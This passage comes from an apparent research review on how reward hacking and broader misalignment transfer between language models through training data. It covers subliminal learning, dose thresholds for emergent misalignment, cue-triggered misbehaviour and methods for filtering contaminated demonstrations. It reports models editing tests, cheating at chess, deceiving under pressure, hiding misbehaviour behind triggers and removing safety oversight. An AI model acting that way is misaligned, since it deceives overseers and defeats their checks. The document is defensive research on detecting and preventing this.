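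Dubiński and colleagues trained three students this way and had each play 64 games. The students tried to hack in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% of their games, an average of 58.3%, and won 43.2% of all games. The unmodified model tried to hack in 10.9%. Control students, trained on number lists from the unsteered model or from teachers with random steering vectors of the same strength, did so in at most 7.3%. So neither training on numbers nor an arbitrary disturbance of the teacher can explain the rise.

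This is good evidence that hacking can pass through data that shows no sign of it, since none of the 100,000 lists showed any cheating. But all of the lists came from a teacher that cheated almost every time it could, so the result is not evidence about small shares of contaminated data. The unmodified model also cheated in about one game in nine, so the lists strengthened an existing tendency.

### Why so much data is needed

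Subliminal learning usually takes tens of thousands of examples to demonstrate. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked whether a small set of number lists contains too little information about the trait, or enough information in a noisy form.

The researchers gave the teacher a known steering vector, Δ_T, that made it name a particular animal. The student was the same model with its own vector, Δ_S, which started at zero and was the only part trained. They could then measure transfer directly by how closely the two vectors' directions matched.

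Students trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists, while those trained on the text alone recovered it much less accurately, even with tens of thousands. A few hundred lists therefore contain enough information to recover the vector, but noise in the text keeps students trained on text alone from doing so.

Suppose the trait raises the chance of a certain next token from 50% to 51%. If the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, a single example shows the full shift. A student that trains only on the text gets one random draw each time, which is so noisy that the shift would take about 10,000 draws to reach two standard errors.

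Noise of this kind should average out in a large dataset. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that text and probabilities push the student's first update in almost the same direction. But that direction matches Δ_T poorly in both cases, because the first update points along FΔ_T. F multiplies the component of Δ_T along each of its eigenvectors by the corresponding eigenvalue λᵢ, so components that strongly affect number lists dominate the update and those that barely affect them almost vanish. More data give a better estimate of FΔ_T but do not remove this distortion.

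Further updates do remove it, slowly. After k updates with step size η, the student has learned a fraction

1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵏ

of component i. If ηλᵢ is 0.1, the student learns almost the whole component within 100 updates. If ηλᵢ is 0.001, it learns less than 10% in that time and needs about 3,000 updates to reach 95%. With full probabilities the student can simply keep training until it has learned the faint components too.

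With text, the same process magnifies the noise. A dataset of N tokens leaves a random error in the update with variance of about λᵢ/N along component i, which is too small to notice at first. Undoing the distortion amounts to dividing by λᵢ, so the variance of the error in what the student learns approaches

(λᵢ/N) / λᵢ² = 1/(Nλᵢ).

The weakest components have the largest errors. Because the error is fixed in the dataset, training longer on the same text makes this worse, while a larger N reduces it.

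The experiments fit this account. With 500 lists, the student's error was lowest after 100 updates and then grew. By update 1,000 it was about 2.8 times the error of a student that had learned nothing. With 8,000 lists, the student kept improving until update 880. Sampling new answers to the same 500 prompts worked as well as adding new prompts, as expected if the problem is noise rather than missing information.

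Chen and colleagues studied only small steering vectors, for which the approximations behind these formulas hold best. Ordinary fine-tuning can change a model in more complicated ways. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher model to count letters. A student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, up from 27.3%, while the best single steering vector they could find reached 48.8%.

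Results with ordinary fine-tuning also suggest that repeating a smaller set of examples transfers less of a teacher's hidden traits than training on more distinct ones. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) held training at 60,000 examples, counting repeats, and found stronger transfer when more of the examples were distinct. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) found that more passes over fewer distinct examples kept most of a teacher's skill while substantially reducing the transfer of a hidden preference.

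### More data or a worse teacher

Dong and colleagues also measured how transfer grows with the number of examples. They prompted a teacher model to be evil, had it write number lists, trained students on different numbers of these lists, and asked each student 300 open questions. One student, asked for a way to make money quickly, suggested online scams. Three AI judges rated 2.0% of a control student's answers unsafe, compared with 10.7% after 10,000 lists, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000. Human judges gave similar figures. These students learned from text, and their misbehaviour rose steadily with no sign of a threshold.

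In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) report a sudden jump in sycophancy with far less data. They trained one copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, to agree with users' false statements, and had it write lists of 20 random numbers. They then trained a better-behaved copy on between 100 and 8,000 of these lists. Its rate of sycophantic answers rose by more than 50 percentage points, to around 94%, at about 250 lists and changed little with more.

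This result is hard to trust. The judge was a small model that scores how similar two sentences are, and a reply that corrects a false statement can share most of its words with one that endorses it. The student also became about as sycophantic as its teacher, whereas every student in *Beyond Owls* fell short of its teacher despite training on far more data.

The strength of the teacher's bad behaviour matters as well. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, used steering to weaken the tendency of two teachers to refuse harmful requests. Each teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts at each of five steering strengths, and the researchers trained a separate student on each set of answers. The transfer ratio is

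τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (steered teacher's rate − unsteered teacher's rate),

where each rate is the share of 100 harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. A ratio of 0 means no transfer and 1 means full transfer. The table leaves out the weakest setting, where the teachers had changed too little for the ratio to mean much.

| Steering strength | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Its student | τ | Llama-2-7B teacher | Its student | τ |
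|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| −0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| −0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| −0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

The Llama student stayed close to its control until the teacher was almost completely compromised. A teacher that complied with 45% of harmful requests had hardly any effect on it. The Qwen student changed more gradually, although its rise from 6% to 12% at the weakest setting shown could be due to chance, since there were only 100 requests.

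This experiment produced large effects with at most 1,000 answers, far fewer than the number-list experiments needed. The trait may have been less well hidden. A teacher less inclined to refuse may also write fewer warnings and caveats when answering harmless questions, and a student could learn that visible style. König and colleagues did not try steering the teachers in random directions, which would have shown whether disturbing a teacher in any way weakens its student's refusals.

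### What a small share of hidden data would do

In all these experiments, the biased teacher wrote the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues' equations give a rough prediction for mixtures, though nobody has tested it on reward hacking. Suppose a share s of the number lists comes from the steered teacher and the rest from the unmodified base model. The probabilities in the combined data then shift only s times as much, so the student moves towards sΔ_T, a weaker version of the trait.

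The signal shrinks while the noise stays the same, so the student needs more data to detect the signal. Because the variance of the noise falls in proportion to 1/N, keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio takes 1/s² times as many lists in total. At a share of 1%, the student needs 10,000 times as many lists in total and 100 times as many from the biased teacher. Even then, it would learn the trait at only a hundredth of its full strength.

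In König and colleagues' experiments, reducing the steering strength by 60%, from −0.25 to −0.10, cut the Qwen student's rate of unsafe answers from 60% to 12% and the Llama student's from 33% to 1%. If dilution acts like weaker steering, replacing 60% of the data with clean answers from the base model might remove most of the effect.

The prediction assumes that the clean lists are responses to the same kind of prompt as the biased lists, so that they counteract the trait. Unrelated clean data would counteract it less. The prediction also assumes that nothing in the prompts marks the biased lists, since Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen transfer when a trigger marks the biased data.

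### Honest answers written under a prompt to hack

Hacking can also spread through honest answers. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails that test, so the model can pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required a special case, and said it would get no reward otherwise. The model hacked in 28% of its answers.

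The researchers drew ten answers to each problem and kept only the honest ones. An AI judge screened out the hacks, and a manual check caught two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 answers, with the model's reasoning included. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on them, once with the system prompt and once without it.

On new problems of the same kind, the model trained without the prompt hacked significantly more than the original GPT-4o-mini, and the model trained with the prompt hacked less. Training on honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. The ordinary training kept the prompt that encouraged hacking, which may have reduced the hacking measured by teaching the model to hack mainly when told to. Training on hacks without the prompt produced the most hacking.

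The SFT loss helps explain why removing the prompt matters. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that when a teacher writes under a prompt s* and the student trains without it, the loss equals a constant plus the average over x of

KL( p(y | x, s*) ‖ π(y | x) ),

where x is the task, y the response, p the prompted teacher and π the student. The loss is lowest when the student behaves without the prompt as the teacher behaved with it. Removing the hacks changes the final answers the student imitates, but leaves much of the reasoning that the prompt encouraged. When the prompt stays in training, the student imitates its own usual behaviour under that prompt minus the hacks, so it learns to hack less.

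The reasoning did show signs of the prompt. An AI judge found that 50% of the 146 answers mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% recognised that a test was wrong. In one problem, the model had to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error and considered writing code to work around it, but then wrote a correct program, so a filter that checked only the program would have found nothing wrong.

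The effect is therefore not purely subliminal learning. When the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same answers without the prompt, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less. But in every model, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* attributes at least part of the effect to the visible reasoning, but allows that GPT-4o-mini may also have learned from a hidden signal in its own answers. The experiment did not include training on the programs alone, which would have separated the two explanations.

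The result covers one kind of coding task, and the researchers think it almost certainly does not explain why current frontier models hack. It does show that training on a dataset with no visible hacks can still increase hacking. As in the chess experiment, though, all of the data came from a model pushed towards hacking.

### Hidden and visible doses compared

Another experiment in *Beyond Owls* used both visible demonstrations and number lists to teach the same behaviour to the same base model, so the two can be compared fairly directly. The researchers first trained Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, using 226 examples of this behaviour and 2,283 others with English answers. The trained teachers answered in French for 95.5% of prompts with a female name.

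Students trained on about 90,000 of the teachers' number lists, using the teachers' probabilities, answered in French for 23.5% of the target prompts, and never for prompts with male names or no name. That was a quarter of the effect from roughly 400 times as many examples. The lists were unusually effective because the researchers had kept the half of the answers most characteristic of the teacher. A student trained only on a different teacher's text, not its probabilities, first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, and after 4.5 million it did so for 8.5% of the target prompts.

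| Study | Examples without visible misbehaviour | Student learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues, chess | 100,000 number lists | Probabilities | Hacking in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, French | about 90,000 number lists | Probabilities | French after a female name: 23.5%, against 0% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, French | 4.5 million number lists | Text | French after a female name: 8.5%, against 0% |
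| Dong and colleagues | 10,000 to 40,000 number lists | Text | Unsafe answers: 10.7% to 33.7%, against 2.0% |
| König and colleagues, Qwen | up to 1,000 harmless answers | Text | Unsafe answers: up to 60%, against 6% |
| Vir and Bhatnagar | 250 number lists | Text | Sycophantic answers: about 94%, by a weak judge |
| ariana_azarbal and colleagues | 146 honest answers | Text, including reasoning | More hacking than the original model |

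Visible hacks induce cheating at much lower doses than hidden data does. EleutherAI's model exploited graders in 35% of attempts after training on about 300 exploits, and Khalifa and colleagues found that about 187 hacks among 15,599 examples were enough to induce hacking when RL followed. The small-dose results in the table come from ordinary prose or reasoning that may contain visible hints, or depend on a judge too weak to be reliable. No study in the table followed the hidden data with RL that rewards hacks, so a much smaller hidden dose might still leave a tendency to hack that RL could strengthen.

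Khalifa and colleagues' clean run, which trained Qwen2.5-7B on roughly 15,400 honest solutions from o4-mini, comes closest to testing this. Hacking stayed near zero throughout RL, so any hidden trace of o4-mini's cheating had no noticeable effect. This was expected because o4-mini seldom cheated, Qwen saw only text, and the two models came from different companies.

Hidden transfer is weaker when the student and teacher have different base models, but it can still occur. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron student on the answers of their Qwen letter-counting teacher, the student's accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. Dong and colleagues did transfer traits between model families. They told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed every mention of "GPT" from the data it produced. After training on 100,000 examples, a Gemma student ranked GPT first among possible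 names for itself.

Small changes to the set-up can affect whether a trait passes from teacher to student, even when both are copies of one model. The French backdoor transferred well when LoRA trained only the attention layers of teacher and student, but the student answered in French at most 1.0% of the time when LoRA of the same rank trained all the layers. *Subliminal Steering* found meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models.

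Data can carry a trace of a trait even when the students trained on them do not pick it up. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that best explained a set of number lists, and recovered prompts naming the teacher's favourite animal even from lists that had not passed the preference on to students. When they changed how the students were trained, for example by updating only the part of the model that represents individual tokens, some of those students did pick up the preference.

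## How much bad data makes the misbehaviour spread beyond cheating?

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to lie, weaken oversight or give dangerous advice. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this spread, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Most of this misbehaviour disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

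The measured rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the test. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the rate on the eight questions rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

One explanation for why the misbehaviour spreads is that a model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text. Insecure code or reckless advice is more likely to come from a malicious or careless character, so training on it strengthens that character in every context. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI supported this explanation by finding a feature inside GPT-4o that they call "toxic persona". Strengthening the feature made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better.

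If bad data work as evidence about their author, bad data from several fields should have a stronger effect than the same amount from one. Nadaf found that a fixed amount of bad data caused more broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B when it was spread over four fields, even after allowing for the effects of simply combining them. The result comes from one model, but it suggests that a teacher that cheats in many subjects could do more damage than one that produces the same number of hacks in one subject.

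### Reward hacks as training data

Reward hacks seem to cause fewer openly malicious answers than bad advice does. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding solutions that changed, skipped or special-cased the tests. They also examined a version of o3-mini that had learned during RL to hack about 80% of the time. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, which counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers.

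In other tests, however, both models more often gave confident answers to questions they lacked the tools to answer, and more often removed safety oversight when it conflicted with another goal. GPT-4o also invented more facts about events after its training data ended. The researchers compared each model with one trained on similar tasks without hacking, so fine-tuning or RL alone does not explain the increases. But they did not mix honest solutions in with the hacks, so these results do not show how much bad data it takes to cause these changes.

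*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports that hacking on harmless tasks generalises to misaligned behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) count it as a demonstration of emergent misalignment. OpenAI's test used a stricter grader than Betley and colleagues' original one, which may explain part of the disagreement about whether hacks cause broad misalignment.

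Hacking can also spread to situations with higher stakes. Training on low-harm hacks raised GPT-4.1's hacking on serious-harm tasks from 28% to 78%. In the same experiment, the researchers trained another copy only on low-harm tasks without oversight. Its hacking rate rose from 23% to 50% on tasks where a successful hack required both causing serious harm and evading oversight. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini showed no significant change in the same test.

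The training data for that experiment contained about 750 of these tasks and about 10,000 two-digit additions, so hacks made up at most 7% of the examples. The additions probably did little to counteract the hacks, since an addition problem offers nothing to hack, but the researchers did not check this or try other proportions of hacks. The tasks all had a similar structure and explained how the reward would be calculated, which probably helped hacking carry over from one task to another.

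### Thresholds on ordinary questions

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared at 25% (1,500 examples) when the bad data was subtly wrong health advice, and at 75% (4,500 examples) when it was insecure code. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5% (300 examples), while the misalignment score was still zero.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* also trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, with 10% to 90% of them wrong. In finance, health and law, misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the data was wrong. In code, it did not appear at any percentage tested. These moral alignment results do not support the paper's warning about 10% to 25% wrong data.

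The two studies used the same model and dataset size but found very different thresholds for health advice, 25% and above 75%. One likely reason is that *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* tested only the model's most likely answers. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in twenty could score zero for harmful answers on that test.

Honesty tests seem to detect the effects of much smaller doses of bad data. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed wrong medical advice into ordinary instruction data. They measured whether models trained on the mixture would contradict their own beliefs under pressure, such as by telling customers that a product was safe despite having reason to think otherwise. With 1% bad data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score was 25% below the original model's, and Llama-3.1-8B's was 8% below.

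These figures also depend on the baseline. With 2% bad data, Llama's score was 10% below the original model's but about 40% below that of a model trained only on the clean instruction data. The clean-trained model is the better baseline because it separates the effect of the bad examples from the effect of fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues also used a second benchmark, which compares a model's reasoning with its final answer. They conclude that Qwen became more deceptive at 2% bad data and Llama only at around 30%. The evidence for both thresholds is weak:

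| Share of bad data | Deception rate, Qwen2.5-7B | Deception rate, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean data only) | 18.9% | 25.7% |
| 2% | 22.8% | – |
| 5% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| 10% | 26.1% | 26.0% |
| 20% | 26.3% | 23.5% |
| 30% | – | 30.6% |
| 50% | – | 26.7% |

Qwen's percentages are consistent with a test of about 180 scenarios. The rise at 2% bad data would then be roughly seven scenarios, which could easily be chance. The steady increase at higher shares of bad data is more convincing. Llama's rate peaked at 30% bad data and fell at 50%, which looks more like noise than a threshold.

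A model's earlier training may shift these thresholds too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used small models in an artificial setting and varied the share of pretraining data that showed the bad variant of each task. Raising that share from 32.5% to 100% had little effect on how broadly misalignment spread after training on an easy task. For a hard task, the ratio of spread to change on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

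### Misbehaviour behind a cue

Dubiński and colleagues showed that diluting bad data can hide misalignment instead of removing it. In what they call conditional misalignment, the model behaves normally on ordinary prompts but misbehaves on prompts that resemble the bad data.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. When asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

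Their experiments with insecure code, where the cue was the Python string format, show how little dilution can achieve once a cue is present.

| Model | Insecure code in the data | Misaligned answers with the cue | Misaligned answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 22.3% | below 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 25.0% | below 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 31.2% | below 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 43.3% | below 2.1% |

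Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% barely changed how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers when the cue was present. Some misalignment remained even at 5%. On some questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell at higher shares, a pattern the averages don't show.

Clean data worked better when it came after the bad data than when the two were mixed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. With the cue, the model then gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, compared with 22.3% when they mixed the two kinds of data. The 0.41% was still about ten times the rate without the cue. Souly and colleagues similarly found that backdoors faded with later clean training but persisted when clean data was mixed in with the bad.

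Conditional misalignment can also occur without dilution. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three open models on 1,247 pieces of harmful medical advice and no clean data. Every training prompt asked the model to put its answer between two tags. The models later gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time when a prompt contained this instruction, and at most 1.0% of the time when it did not. Adding clean medical data made little difference.

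Clarke and colleagues' regression would not predict this, because in their model a trigger gets stronger only when clean data show that the task alone does not call for the bad behaviour. A conspicuous instruction in every prompt may be easier to learn from than a user's name. The separation was also weaker for financial advice, where two of Saxena's models gave misaligned answers about 14% and 16% of the time without the instruction.

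A threshold measured on ordinary questions cannot show that smaller shares of bad data are safe, because misalignment can be conditional, appearing only when the prompt contains a certain cue. For GPT-4o trained on insecure code, OpenAI measured a threshold of 75% with ordinary questions, but Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment at 5% by adding a cue. They could choose the cue easily because they knew what the bad data looked like, but a developer who does not know that the data are contaminated would not know which cue to try.

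For accidental reward hacks, likely cues for misbehaviour include coding tasks, visible tests and access to a computer. MacDiarmid and colleagues' reward-hacking model fits this pattern. Safety training removed its misalignment in chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained in evaluations where the model acted as an agent.

### How far to trust the measurements

Most of these rates come from another language model that scores each answer. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A difference of a few points between two studies may therefore come from the judge. They also object that many studies ask only about 50 questions, and some ask fewer than ten. They add that fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities in ways that resemble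 misalignment.

Their most serious objection is that odd but harmless data can also produce misaligned answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% of the time after training on crude toilet humour and similar material. A rate of about 5% after training on bad advice could therefore come from the data's strangeness rather than its harmfulness. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports misalignment after training on aligned data.

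Betley and colleagues found that insecure code caused less misalignment when it was presented as teaching material, and took this as evidence that the apparent intent behind the code matters. Nadaf's results raise doubts about this, because the ordinary test did not show that difference in Qwen2.5-14B. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the same code presented as teaching material led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

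Low rates are also hard to measure. If a model gives no misaligned answers when asked eight questions 100 times each, its true rate could still be almost 0.4%. It could be even higher because answers to the same question tend to be alike.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* partly answers these criticisms by repeating its main test with cut-offs from 50 to 90 on the judge's scale. The rates changed with the cut-off, but the difference between models before and after fine-tuning kept the same pattern in all four models and three tasks. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies.

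OpenAI's results suggest that checking for incoherent answers also helps. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, including harmless data, misaligned and incoherent answers increased together. After they excluded the versions that were too incoherent, the misalignment rate was below 1% for every dataset.

Domingues and colleagues, who include three of the critics, built a larger benchmark in response. It has 3,202 test items for eight kinds of misbehaviour and leaves out items on the subject of the training data. For each kind, it compares the rate r before fine-tuning with the rate r′ afterwards:

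Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A Δ of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves every time. If a model initially deceives in 60% of cases, a Δ of 0.31 means a rise to about 72%.

They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 bad datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls changed very little. Fine-tuning alone therefore cannot explain the misalignment. The controls do not resolve the objection about odd data, though, because ordinary good answers are not odd.

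The benchmark also shows that the usual eight questions can miss real changes. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18. Training on wrong mathematics also produced none, but deception rose by 0.31. Susceptibility ranged from 0.001 to 0.565 across models and was not clearly related to their size. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

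### Compared with the dose for hacking

The table lists the experiments that varied the share of bad data or tested for a cue. All of them used supervised fine-tuning without later RL.

| Study | Model | Bad data | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Wrong health advice | 25% | Misalignment appears on ordinary questions |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | 75% | Misalignment appears on ordinary questions |
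| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Either of these | 5% | Internal feature more active, no misaligned answers |
| *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* | GPT-4o | Wrong finance, health or legal answers | above 75% | Noticeable misalignment |
| *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* | GPT-4o | Wrong code | 10% to 90% | No effect on moral alignment |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong medical advice | 1% | Honesty score 25% below the original model's |
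| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong medical advice | 1% | Honesty score 8% below the original model's |
| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o | Poisonous fish recipes | 20% | 0% on ordinary questions, up to 8.7% on three sea-themed ones |
| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% | Below 0.4% on ordinary questions, 22.3% with a cue |
| Saxena | Three open models | Harmful medical advice | 100% | At most 1.0% without the cue, 12.2% to 22.8% with it |

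Models appear to need much more bad data to give openly malicious answers to ordinary questions than to hack. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, about 187 hacks, or 1.2% of the data, were enough for two models to hack almost every puzzle after RL. In OpenAI's test, the smallest amount that produced misaligned answers was 1,500 pieces of bad health advice, and 6,000 reward hacks produced none.

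The gap between the share of bad data that causes hacking and the share that causes wider misbehaviour is smaller or absent when the misbehaviour is less obvious. Misalignment that shows only when a cue is present appeared at 5% bad data, and honesty may decline at 1%, which is close to the share that was enough for hacking. But these results come from training on insecure code and wrong medical advice, not on reward hacks. None of the experiments measured how deception or sabotage of oversight changes with the share of reward hacks in the training data.

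The comparison is also uneven because RL had already amplified the hacking in Khalifa and colleagues' models. Their RL runs generated 160,000 answers. If half of those were hacks, a model that began with 187 borrowed examples would have produced 80,000 of its own, and RL would have rewarded them. The original share of contaminated data may therefore matter for wider misbehaviour mainly because it helps determine whether RL amplifies the hacking.

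However, heavy hacking does not always lead to broad misalignment. It did in MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, but OpenAI's o3-mini hacked about 80% of the time and gave no openly malicious answers. Researchers could test whether 1.2% contaminated data can lead to more than cheating by asking Khalifa and colleagues' contaminated and clean models general questions after RL, both in plain form and written as coding tasks.

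## How can training data be checked and cleaned?

Demonstrations need more checking when the model that wrote them cheats more often, and recent models have cheated often on hard tasks. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take eight hours or more involved cheating.

Developers usually keep only successful runs as demonstrations. If a developer trained a student model on METR's successful runs without further checks, at least 16% of the demonstrations would be contaminated. Data that was 1.2% contaminated corrupted two of Khalifa and colleagues' models.

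### Why test rates differ from rates in training data

A model's cheating rate depends heavily on what the task lets it do. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming-contest problems and labelled those whose final files contained a shortcut, such as a weakened test or a copied output. Shortcuts appeared in 19.7% of attempts, but the prompts encouraged cheating, and one told the model to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY".

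The researchers then removed the encouragement. Without it, the model took shortcuts in 19.5% of 3,040 attempts when it could edit the tests, nearly always by changing them, and in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts when it could not. The two sets used different problems, and the second prompt still made passing the tests the model's only goal. Even so, the gap suggests a developer can prevent much contamination by making test files read-only while the teacher writes the data.

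Tests can also underestimate how often a model cheats. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the task's permitted scope. It uses a language model to look for such actions and treats the results as lower bounds, because that model may miss some.

| Source | Setting | Runs counted | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Prompts that encouraged cheating | All | 19.7% |
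| METR | Tasks of eight hours or more | Successful | At least 16% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Read-only tests, no encouragement | All | 0.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Editable tests, no encouragement | All | 19.5% |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Arithmetic puzzles, o4-mini | Successful | 1.2% |

### How keeping only passing answers concentrates hacks

Suppose a teacher passes honestly in a fraction a of its attempts and passes by hacking in a fraction h. If the developer keeps every passing attempt, the contamination share is

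h / (a + h).

Filtering out failed demonstrations divides the share that are successful hacks by the pass rate, so it raises that share more when the teacher is weaker at the task.

| Honest passes | Successful hacks | Share of hacks after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 2% | 16.7% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 80% |

Khalifa and colleagues' filter hardly changed the share of shortcuts, because o4-mini passed about 97% of the puzzles. The effect was larger in Jiang and colleagues' read-only test without encouragement, where about half of the 37 shortcuts passed the visible tests. Those passing shortcuts were roughly 0.5% of all attempts but about 1.6% of passing attempts, because only 28% of attempts passed.

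Sampling until something passes can greatly increase the share of hacks in a dataset. Suppose half of the problems match the first row of the table and half match the last. If a developer draws 100 answers to each problem and keeps every pass, 6% of the dataset will be hacks. If the developer instead keeps drawing until each problem has one passing answer, the share rises to 42%, because the hard problems then supply half of the data.

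A simple safeguard is to drop problems that the teacher rarely passes. If every remaining problem has a pass rate of at least 20%, filtering can raise the share of hacks at most fivefold. But the student also loses the hardest problems, which may be the ones the developer most wants it to learn from.

### How many examples to inspect

If a fraction s of the examples are hacks, a random sample of n examples contains none with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the sample needs

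n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − s).

Inspectors who overlook some hacks need larger samples. The last column assumes that they recognise 80% of the hacks they see.

| Contamination share | Sample needed if inspectors recognise every hack | Sample needed if they recognise 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 37,446 |

Jiang and colleagues saw no cheating in 160 early attempts with read-only tests, but a later sample of 4,000 showed a rate of about 0.9%. At that rate, 160 independent attempts would contain no cheating about 23% of the time. The true chance of seeing none was probably higher, because all 37 cases in the larger sample came from 10 of the 125 problems.

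Inspectors can use such clustering to find hacks by checking fewer examples. If 1% of a dataset is hacks and all of them are in the hardest tenth of the problems, hacks make up 10% of the examples there. A random sample of 29 examples from that tenth has the same 95% chance of including at least one hack as a sample of 299 from the whole dataset. Some examples should still be drawn at random from the whole dataset, in case the hacks are somewhere else.

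Finding no hacks in a sample only sets an upper limit on their share of the dataset. If a sample of 299 examples contains none, the developer can be 95% confident that the share is below about 1%. A share that low could still be harmful, since 1.2% was enough to corrupt two models and nobody has tested lower shares in the same way.

### What a filter leaves behind

A filter that catches 90% of the 187 hacks in Khalifa and colleagues' data would leave about 19, or 0.12% of the examples. No study has tested whether training on this many hacks is safe. RL can amplify habits that are much rarer than this in a model's answers, so we can't assume the remaining hacks are harmless.

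To estimate how many hacks a filter misses, a developer can plant known hacks in the data and count how many the filter finds. If it finds a fraction d of the planted hacks and flags F real ones, about F(1 − d)/d real hacks remain. For example, if it finds 90% of the planted hacks and 168 real ones, about 19 real hacks remain. The estimate is rough when there are few planted hacks. Finding 47 out of 50 is consistent with a detection rate from about 83% to 99%. Planted hacks may also be more obvious than real ones, which would make the measured detection rate too high.

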